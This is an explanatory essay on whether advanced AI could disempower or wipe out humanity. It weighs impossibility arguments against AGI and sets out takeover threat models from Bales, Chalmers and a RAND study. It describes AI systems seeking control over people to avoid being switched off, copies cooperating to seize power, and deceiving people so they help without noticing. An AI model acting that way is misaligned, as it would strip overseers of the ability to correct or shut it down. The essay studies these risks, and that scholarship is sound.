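# Could Advanced AI Disempower Humanity? The Arguments That It Is Impossible, Distant, Improbable or Likely

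## What does it mean to say that AI could, might or will disempower humanity?

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters disagree about how seriously to take it. Some say it cannot happen, others expect it as the normal result of building advanced AI, and many in between think it is far off, improbable, or probable enough to justify costly precautions. These positions need different evidence, so a good argument for one may not support another.

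The worry predates computers. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler claimed in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that people were creating their own successors and that the supremacy of machines was "simply a question of time", though he gave no date. He expected people to survive, kept by machines roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and treated kindly because machines would still need people to feed and repair them. Even so, he urged his readers to destroy every machine. The mathematician Alan Turing was more guarded. In a BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he asked where people would stand if machines came to think better than people do. He said this danger would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years "if it comes at all", and called it "remote but not astronomically remote".

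### The outcomes and the machines

Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, with or without deaths. Butler's domesticated humans are an example. Disempowerment could happen through a takeover, but people could also give up control gradually. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, that humans might hand power to AI systems voluntarily because the systems do useful work, as when a military lets AI run its drones. Extinction implies disempowerment, since an extinct species controls nothing, but humanity could also be disempowered and survive. Extinction by AI therefore can't be more probable than disempowerment by AI.

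An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most scholars include both. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one author who restricts the term to extinction. A global catastrophe can be less severe, such as a pandemic that harms everyone alive but leaves later generations able to recover. Forecasting studies often define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

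"P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability someone assigns to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. People use it for different outcomes and time limits, so the number means little unless they specify both. Someone who counts Butler's well-fed humans as doomed will report a higher figure than someone who counts only extinction, even if both expect the same future.

The terms for the AI systems are also used inconsistently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all of it. But OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described AGI as a system that can solve "human-level problems", while Vold and Harris define general intelligence as the ability to apply one core set of mental resources to many tasks. A system could meet Vold and Harris's definition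 and still be worse than a competent adult at most jobs. In a July 2026 interview published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford philosopher says that one common mistake in the field is using the same words to forecast very different things.

An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles collecting them instead of trying to win. That misalignment put nobody in danger. Misalignment can lead to a takeover only if the system is able to take over and has some reason to try. The much-disputed thesis of instrumental convergence is meant to explain why a system would have such a reason. It holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful,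 including power.

### From "possible" to "nearly certain"

Philosophers sort uses of "can" and "cannot" by what makes them true. *Varieties of Modality* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives these examples: nobody can be a married bachelor, because of what the words mean; nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature; nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast; and Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence clears him. "AI could take over" can be read in each of these ways. Claims about how probable a takeover is go a step further.

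| Claim about AI takeover | What establishes it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| It is logically possible | A description free of contradiction | A contradiction in the description |
| It is physically possible | An actual case, or a derivation from known laws | A law of nature that it would break |
| It is achievable in practice | A workable route, given the resources and skill people will have | An obstacle that will hold for the period in question |
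| What we know does not rule it out | A check that the evidence leaves it open | Evidence that excludes it |
| It is probable enough to matter | A probability and a stake that together justify action | A much lower probability, or a response that costs more than it saves |
| It is more likely than not | Reasons that outweigh all the alternatives combined | Alternatives that together reach 50% |
| It is nearly certain | Reasons to think that almost every way of escape will fail | One way of escape with a substantial chance of success |

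The first three rows concern the world. Whatever is achievable is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. The simplest way to prove that something is possible is to give an example, since whatever is actually true is possibly true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* puts it. There is no example of an AI takeover, so people who argue that one is possible have to rely on cases that resemble it, and their critics can dispute the resemblance.

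The fourth row concerns possibility relative to our evidence, which philosophers call epistemic possibility. It does not really rank above the third row. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains that this kind of possibility cuts across the others, so we can't infer facts about one from facts about another. For someone who has never worked out the square root of 289, it might not be 17, although no other answer is mathematically possible. Conversely, the human species might never have existed, but nobody can sensibly say that, for all we know, it never has. So someone who says "we can't rule takeover out" has not shown that the laws of nature permit it, because it may be impossible for reasons we don't know.

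The last three rows give numbers for what the fourth leaves unspecified. Those numbers limit what someone can consistently believe about the first three. Takeover cannot happen unless it is achievable, so anyone who gives takeover a 20% chance must think there is at least a 20% chance that it is achievable.

Denying the weakest claim takes a very strong argument, while denying the strongest takes a fairly modest one. A critic who refutes the claim that takeover is nearly certain still has to answer someone who puts its probability at 40%. Similarly, a defender who shows that takeover is physically possible has not given a reason to expect it.

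Vold and Harris give a clear example of an argument near the bottom of the scale. They reconstruct the classic case for concern roughly as follows. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other intelligence, and we may not be able to control a system with that advantage. A system's intelligence does not logically limit its goals, so an uncontrollable system could have goals at odds with human values. AI systems are also likely to converge on subgoals that harm human interests. Therefore, it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

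Even if every premise is true, the probability of takeover could be close to zero, for instance because nobody ever builds such a system. Vold and Harris say that they are not assigning probabilities. Their argument also seems to mix two kinds of claim. "Possible to build" is a claim about the world, while "may not be able to control" sounds like a statement that we don't know. If it is, the conclusion should be weaker: *for all we know*, it is possible to build such systems. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments in this area as attempts to show that something is plausible, rather than very probable or proven, and this argument fits that description.

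### Whose knowledge, and how small a chance

"Could" usually belongs to the first three rows and "will" to the last two. "Might" belongs to the fourth, and using it raises the separate question of whose knowledge counts.

On the simplest view, "AI might take over" is true if the speaker's own information doesn't rule a takeover out. But then a speaker could make the claim true just by staying uninformed, and most people think that a better-informed listener can correct it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore also considers the information held by the audience or the relevant community, and even information that nobody has yet collected. The philosopher Ian Hacking supplied the standard example of the last kind. The mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would show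 that the wrecked ship sank at least thirty miles further south. Hacking concludes that the mate said something false, because the evidence was there to check. By that standard, "AI might take over" implies that a competent examination of the available evidence would not rule a takeover out.

A second difficulty is how much it takes to rule something out. If it takes a logical proof, almost nothing about the future can be ruled out, and saying that AI "might" disempower humanity becomes trivial. One proposal is that something is possible for you if its probability, given what you know, is at least some threshold *x*, but there is no agreed value for *x*. Two people who both put the probability of takeover at one in 100,000 can therefore argue over whether it can't happen or might, even though they disagree only about *x*.

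How probable an outcome must be to matter in practice depends partly on the stakes. Hardly anyone cares about a 1% chance of rain, but Ord points out that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths (1% of a world population of about eight billion), more than died in the Second World War, even before counting future generations. Someone can therefore call an AI takeover improbable and still agree that it is probable enough to matter.

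### Dates and conditions

None of the seven claims contains a date, and adding one can change whether a claim is true. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of takeover is 1% in every year that it has not already happened. Someone who believed this could truthfully say that takeover is improbable this decade (about 10%), more likely than not within a century (about 63%), and almost certain eventually (more than 99% over five centuries). The last conclusion depends on the yearly chance not falling too quickly. If it began at 1% and halved each year, perhaps because safety methods kept improving, the total would never reach 2%.

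Real forecasts are usually vaguer than that. Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world and of at least doubling the pace of science is 2038, meaning he thinks it is as likely to arrive before then as after. His 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred, so "it could be very soon" and "it could be a century away" are both fair summaries of his view. His date is also for a capability, and a system that is able to take over may never do so. Forecasting "could" instead of "will" is another of the mistakes on his list.

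Many claims about takeover also begin with an "if", often an unspoken one. Suppose that someone gives a 50% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance of takeover if they do. Suppose too that takeover cannot happen without superintelligence. Then:

P(takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover | superintelligence) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The vertical bar means "given", so the 20% is a conditional probability and the 10% is an unconditional one. Two people who share all these beliefs can appear to disagree if one quotes 20% and the other quotes 10%. Ord's estimate for nuclear war has the same structure. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%. The product is one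 in a thousand, which is one-twentieth of the 2% conditional figure.

People can also give the same probability of AI takeover for different reasons. One person might put the chance of superintelligence at 50% and the chance that it takes over, if built, at 20%, which gives 10% overall. Another might put the chance of superintelligence at only 10% but consider takeover certain if it is built. The first has reason to work on making superintelligence safer, while the second sees no point in anything except making sure that nobody builds it.

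The assumption that takeover requires superintelligence may also be wrong. Bales and colleagues note that AI systems are easy to copy, and that a large population of capable but not superintelligent systems might seize power by cooperating. If takeover has a 2% chance in the half of cases without superintelligence, the total probability rises from 10% to 11%. Estimates may also be conditional on what people do to prevent takeover. The chance of takeover if nobody tries to prevent it is presumably higher than the chance given the efforts people will actually make.

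### Two common slips

It is a mistake to conclude that something is likely because it is conceivable. Turing observed that hardly anyone would dispute the theoretical possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede us, but nobody worries about it because we have lived with them for so long without their growing much cleverer. He thought machines were different because the danger from them might come sooner.

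Vivid detail encourages the slip, because people tend to find a story more likely as it gains detail, although each added detail can only make it less likely, as Robert Wiblin remarked when interviewing Ord for 80,000 Hours. "An AI system takes over" must be at least as probable as "an AI system takes over by copying itself abroad and bribing a laboratory". Ord partly agreed, but warned that it is too easy to win arguments by attributing a bias to the other side. The same logic limits sceptics' arguments, since refuting one detailed story removes only that story's share of the total probability.

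"AI might take over" can be true in the weakest sense of "might" and still lead an audience to believe that somebody has evidence for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account from the philosophers Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew in which nearly anything that is not a necessary truth or falsehood is epistemically possible. On this account, mentioning such a possibility would normally be pointless, so listeners assume that a speaker who does mention it has some serious reason.

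The other mistake is to treat something unproven as impossible. Turing considered the objection that nobody knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain. He agreed entirely, but said this left open whether anyone would eventually find such a program, and he was inclined to think that someone would. The mistake is especially tempting with existential risk because direct evidence is so scarce. The events in question have no precedent, as Vold and Harris note, so arguments about them have to be theoretical. That is a fair reason to treat any estimate as uncertain, but it doesn't justify an estimate of zero, just as the lack of a proof that takeover is impossible doesn't justify a high one.

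## Is it impossible for machines to match or exceed human intelligence?

The strongest denial of AI takeover is that machines can never have the abilities it would require. Anyone who proved this could ignore when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do. But the proof would have to cover every machine people could ever build, including kinds nobody has thought of.

The most developed attempt to show that this is impossible is a book by Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *Your Book Review*, a reviewer for the blog Astral Codex Ten looked for the best book-length argument against imminent AI doom that engages with the technical issues, and chose theirs.

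### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, define AGI as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Slightly simplified, their argument runs as follows:

1. Building an AGI takes technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
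3. Emulating a system takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of that kind for a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate them in software, and AGI is impossible.

Much depends on what counts as a complex system. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, by the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), lists the seven properties that Landgrebe and Smith say define one. The system's parts and boundaries change over time, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and all four fundamental physical forces affect its behavior. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. Its relation to its surroundings keeps changing, averages over its possible states do not predict its path, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. The weather and the stock market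 are complex systems in this sense, but a simple device engineered to be predictable is not.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, so faster computers won't help. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine, whereas they classify controlled nuclear fusion with a positive energy output as merely beyond present technology. They say that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, which they say already applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

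The argument depends most on premise 4. To support it, they argue that each kind of mathematical model AI researchers use fails for complex systems. They accept that mathematicians will invent new kinds, but say that a model of the mind would require a bigger advance than calculus. They add that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, concluded that no such advance will ever come.

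### Present mathematics and possible mathematics

The philosopher and AI researcher William Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that premise 4 could mean either that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that there cannot be one. The conclusion follows only from the second reading, but he says that the evidence supports only the first.

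Landgrebe and Smith themselves give the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction no matter how it is written, so the proof rules out future programs as well as present ones. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof about complex systems, only a survey of known methods and the opinions of some great physicists. Rapaport asks whether physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have been equally pessimistic about understanding physics.

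Landgrebe and Smith write that there are three types of mathematical logic that a computer can run. Rapaport names three more, and notes that researchers at the university where he and Smith both work had studied one of them for about 40 years. This omission does not by itself undermine the main argument, but it shows the risk of concluding that no method can work because none of the methods one has considered does.

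Premise 2 is more doubtful. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means going through the same steps, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any steps. For example, two programs can sort the same list in different ways. Most AI researchers want the results, which may not require a model of the brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that defy full mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers, both of which people have built.

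Rapaport often describes his opponents as demanding a perfect copy of the mind, which they have since denied. They say their complaint is that nobody can explain, even roughly, how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation, so nobody knows how to engineer an approximation either. The correction is fair, since they count a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for its purpose. But they assume that engineers must understand intelligence before they can produce it. Evolution produced parrots without any such understanding. Developers of large language models train a network on a great deal of text and then test it to find out what it can do, without starting from a theory of how people think. This method may have limits, but an argument about predictive models of the brain doesn't show what they are.

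Simon raises a different problem with the step from premise 4 to the conclusion. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be possible to build something with human-level intelligence even if it is impossible to build software that makes every choice a particular person would make. Copying a particular person's choices would matter to someone who hoped to live forever as a computer program, but only human-level intelligence matters for AGI. In a longer paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), Simon compares a sceptic about AGI to someone who heard the drum machines of the 1980s and said that they couldn't make music because they couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing. The machines did make music, though they sounded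 different from drummers.

Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that any intelligent system, human or not, has to cope with a world full of complex systems, and that computers cannot. Simon replies that this argument fails on either meaning of "cope". If coping means handling the weather and the stock market as well as one could with accurate models of them, people can't do it either. They pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion because they can't be sure of the weather, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means getting by with rules of thumb and approximations, computers can use those too. Computer models of hurricanes are imperfect, but they are among the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes.

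Simon largely grants that some complex systems cannot be modelled accurately, though he notes that NASA's approximations were good enough to change the path of an asteroid seven million miles away. He also acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that a computer can have human-level intelligence. His objections and Rapaport's reduce Landgrebe and Smith's case to a list of hard problems. The comparison with perpetual motion fails because a perpetual motion machine would break a known law of physics, and nobody has identified a law that an AGI would break.

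### The argument from intractability

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) disputes the claim, common among AI companies, that AGI is inevitable and close. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some algorithm for it exists. But a task that is possible in principle can still take longer than the age of the universe, and they argue that no one can find such an algorithm by machine learning in a feasible amount of time. They conclude that AGI in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely.

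They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find an algorithm of limited length whose behaviour is roughly human-like.

The standard she has to meet is very low. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Her algorithm *A* must satisfy:

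P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The last term is the margin by which *A* must beat guessing. This margin may shrink as the situations get more complicated (*n* measures the length of their descriptions), but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*. Dr. Ingenia may fail to find such an algorithm most of the time, so long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

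Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this task is intractable. They use a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. In the hard problem, one is given a stream of examples, each a string of digits labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient solution would yield efficient solutions to a vast range of other problems, and almost all computer scientists believe that no efficient solution exists. If Dr. Ingenia had a learning method that worked, she could run it on the stream. It would do noticeably better than a coin toss exactly when a predicting program exists, so she would have solved the hard problem efficiently. If that can't be done, her method can't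 exist.

But the stream of digits has nothing to do with human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the reduction works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from almost any source of examples, when she needed only a method that learns from people. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for instance, which rules out most of the patterns a learner would otherwise have to consider. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no efficient method learns every pattern that a fast program could generate, and computer scientists have known something close to that since the 1980s.

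Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, though neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even show that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is an easy task.

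To repair the argument, someone would have to describe human behaviour precisely enough to prove things about it, and then prove that this pattern is hard to learn. They would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make a learning system better at some patterns than others. The networks that learned ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited images. Perhaps no design suits human thought, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof of that. One might also argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including those whose results nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts this, because human working memory is small and people use pen and paper, which leaves a record of the steps for a machine to learn from.

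He doesn't claim to have proved that learning from human behaviour is feasible, so van Rooij and colleagues could still be right that it isn't. They also have good reason to say that AGI is not inevitable just because it is possible in principle. But their theorem gives no reason to think AGI is unlikely. Even a corrected theorem would cover only systems that learn to behave like people from examples of human behaviour. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go partly by playing against itself, which trains a system to win whether or not its moves look human.

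### Can anything be "more intelligent" than people?

Another objection is that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence has no single scale. Rapaport asks whether a machine more intelligent than people would have to surpass the best musician, the best politician and the best judge. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Landgrebe and Smith cite as an ally, argues that if intelligence is a way of solving problems, it makes sense only relative to a specific problem. He appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method is better than any other across all possible problems.

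Those theorems average over every possible problem, and most of these problems have no pattern and are of no interest to anyone. As Guerzhoy notes, a good method can exist for any particular problem that a computer can solve. The theorems also apply to people, who are still better than mice at nearly every task in science and military strategy.

The comparison also does not need a single scale. If Ann is better at chess and Bob is better at music, there may be no answer to who is more intelligent. But if Carol beats them both at chess, music and everything else, she ranks first however one weighs the skills. The definition of superintelligence uses only this kind of comparison. The words "nearly all" in the definition leave some cases unclear, such as a system that is far better than people at science and worse at politics, but a term can have unclear cases and still clearly apply in others.

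The simplest clear case of a machine exceeding human intelligence may be a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a system in *Superintelligence* (2014). A software copy of a human mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If it ran a million times faster, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. People could hardly compete with it at anything where time mattered, even though it would have no talent that they lack.

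Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI but doubts that it will rapidly become far more intelligent than us, objects that intelligence is much more than thinking faster. He has a point, since a dog's brain presumably couldn't learn chess at any speed. But Bostrom starts from a mind that already matches a human's, and a fast human-level mind is enough to show that superintelligence is a coherent idea, though not that anyone can build it. If Landgrebe and Smith were right, there would be no human-level machine to speed up. Speed also helps less where progress must wait for something else, such as a clinical trial.

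### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers argued for the opposite conclusion in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at the human level or above, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of any human, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. His argument, in which every step assumes that no "defeater" gets in the way, is roughly that:

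1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban, or a general lack of interest in building such systems could each be a defeater.

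Chalmers's first argument for premise 1 is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it. Landgrebe and Smith deny this. His second argument, which avoids the dispute, is that people should be able to produce human-level intelligence because evolution did so without foresight. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet to work with, but this suggests only that the task takes a lot of time and resources, not that it is impossible.

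To support premise 2, he relies on the idea that people will create AI by a method they can keep improving, as they do most technologies. He accepts that brain emulation may not be such a method, since a perfect emulation would be only as clever as the original brain, though it might run faster.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. It assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, after 25 generations the latest is more than ten times as capable as the first. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never gets much past 21%. Walsh lists diminishing returns among his reasons for doubting a runaway, and logic alone gives no reason to expect the first pattern rather than the second. These calculations also assume that capability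 can be measured on a scale. Chalmers tries to avoid this assumption by choosing one self-reinforcing ability, such as skill at designing AI. He supposes that other important abilities increase along with it, which is an empirical claim that evidence could refute.

If Chalmers's premises are true, superintelligence is achievable in practice, and people or their machines will achieve it unless something intervenes. This conclusion is stronger than the claim that superintelligence is possible, but weaker than a forecast, because it doesn't include the probability of a defeater. Someone who thinks governments will probably ban advanced AI can accept every step and still expect never to see superintelligence. The argument also doesn't cover what a superintelligent system would do to people.

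### What the mathematics of 2026 refutes

Recent achievements by AI systems are relevant to only some claims of impossibility. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two days earlier Anthropic had posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. An internal model found a transformation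 that doesn't, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

These results refute the idea that language models can only retrieve what people have already put into them. Rapaport, although he defends the possibility of AGI, wrote in 2023 that when such models seem to show insight, they are only finding things that were already in the raw data. But nobody had these counterexamples, so they were not in the data. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that attempts to engineer abduction, the forming of promising hypotheses, had "in every case failed to reach even first base". Both solutions required a system to come up with a strange object and then show that it had the right properties. If that counts as search instead of abduction, then search can solve problems that were supposed to require abduction.

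This does not refute Landgrebe and Smith's central claim. Mathematics has strict rules, and a computer can check the answers. For much the same reason, they already accepted that machines could beat people at Go. They consider machines hopeless in open-ended situations, such as minding small children in a playground or answering a heckler with a witty retort, and a proof about four-dimensional spheres is no evidence about either.

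The theorems of computer science also still hold, and the halting problem remains unsolvable. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that finding proofs is intractable in general, and that even in some simple theories of arithmetic there are true statements whose shortest proofs are astronomically long compared with the statements themselves. But we can infer little about any particular case from a theorem about the hardest ones, and a system can fail at most of the problems it tries and still outdo every human mathematician on the rest. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model found a solution or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*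 (2026).

### From "no human-like mind" to "no takeover"

Suppose Landgrebe and Smith are right that no machine will ever have a mind like ours. They infer from this that machines will never rule the world. They argue that runaway growth in machine intelligence would require a machine that could build a better one, that this machine would at first have to persuade people to help it, and that only an AGI could persuade them.

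The last step is hard to defend. They say that computers will never master human conversation, citing chatbots that miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport remarks in passing that a machine with those defects might still rule the world. To rule out takeover, one would have to list the abilities it requires and prove that machines must lack at least one of them. Persuasion may well be one of these abilities, but it is a much narrower task than understanding people as a friend would.

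The limits that Landgrebe and Smith describe apply to humans as well as machines. If nobody can predict a complex system accurately, then human governments can't either, and a takeover requires only that machines do better than their opponents. Simon points out that human intelligence has limits too, but those limits haven't helped chimpanzees. Similarly, machines might still outperform people at the tasks that matter for gaining power, despite the limits on computation.

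Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a machine can have no will and so cannot will a takeover. In whatever sense this is true, it is also true of AlphaGo, which beats the best human players without any desire to win. The danger from a system depends on what it does, and a system can steer towards an outcome without wanting it as a person would. The absence of a human-like will therefore does not settle whether advanced AI would steer towards power.

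One of their impossibility claims would increase the risk from AI if it were true. They argue that machines will never master morality, and they quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's view that AI will have no moral sense in the foreseeable future. A system with no grasp of right and wrong is harmless only if it is also incapable, and if the rest of their argument fails, such a system could be capable.

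## If machines had the abilities, could a takeover still be ruled out?

Even if people build AI systems that outperform them at nearly all cognitive work, someone could still argue that the world these systems would operate in makes a takeover impossible. Computers need electricity, spare parts and some means of acting on physical things. There are about eight billion people, living on every continent. And people currently keep the computers running, so a system that got rid of people would also lose the workers who maintain it.

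These obstacles could make takeover impossible in practice even if no law of nature forbids it. But to rule takeover out, an obstacle has to last as long as people keep building AI. It also has to stop AI systems from gaining control, and gaining control may be much easier than killing everyone.

### From powerful AI to powerless humans

Most arguments for taking an AI takeover seriously are meant to show that AI systems could become very powerful. The philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if they did, it doesn't follow that people would lose power. That would follow if every gain in power required someone else to lose it, but this is true of only some kinds of power.

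Bales separates power *over* others, which is the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do things, which is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways. If someone gains illegitimate power over you, you lose by definition. But if a researcher finds a cure for cancer, both the researcher, who gets rich, and the patients can do more than before. Instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, is the claim that resources such as money help with almost any goal. That is a claim about power to do things, so inferring directly from it that humans will be disempowered switches from one meaning of "power" to the other.

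Power over people isn't always bad for them either. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He therefore distinguishes three things people might suffer. Domination is being under the illegitimate power of AI systems. Incapacitation is losing the ability to find food and shelter, form relationships and build a decent life. Disenfranchisement, the closest to what most writers mean by disempowerment, is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. People could suffer one without the others. If AI systems left the Earth to us and built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, we might live very well but have no say in most of what happened.

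One argument that powerful AI would lead to any of these losses is that AI systems would seek control over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering, such as by switching a system off. Bales notes that this requires a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which a system is strong enough to control people but still weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by them. If AI improves gradually, it will presumably pass through this zone. But perhaps the zone doesn't exist, because any system able to overpower humanity would already be able to do without people.

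This route also works best if a system would gain more from force than from trade. Even the winner of a war suffers losses. People under attack would fight back using whatever AI they still controlled, and if there were several powerful systems, they could ally with some against others. A system that needed human labour might do better to pay for it. Bales adds that economic pressure can also disempower people, but anyone who relies on that possibility has to explain how it would happen.

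The other way is to argue that AI systems would take so much land, energy and raw material that too little would be left for people. They wouldn't need to control anyone, so the Goldilocks zone doesn't matter. But at least one system would need a goal large enough to use up nearly everything. Making as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, might be such a goal, but deciding within the next minute whether to recommend a stock is not.

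Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether AI would radically disempower humanity. Four concern goals, including whether some AI systems will have very large goals and whether people will be unable to make those goals safe. Three concern whether the systems will be more capable than people, whether they will outnumber people, and whether people will voluntarily give them a great deal of power. The other three concern the Goldilocks zone, the advantage of force over trade, and whether AI systems will gain power in ways that deprive others of it. Radical disempowerment could happen without all ten being true, and it would not be certain even if they all were. Bales thinks the existing arguments for the strongest of these claims are speculative and the matter is unsettled. That is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as the automatic result of powerful AI, but it does not rule disempowerment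 out.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND tested the idea that there are too many people in too many places for AI to kill them all. Michael Vermeer, who led the team of three, described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could exterminate humanity, not whether it would try. They did not count catastrophes that left some people alive to rebuild.

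The team's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, reaches different conclusions about the three threats it covers. For nuclear war, the team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Even if an AI system could launch every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive. The team could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out. Some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI system would have to reach them.

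The third threat was deliberate damage to the climate. Vermeer's team concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move as far as the poles. But they found that mass-producing much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they could not say what AI would contribute to it.

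The team also listed four things that an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved, such as factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help and don't notice
- the ability to keep operating once there is nobody left to maintain it

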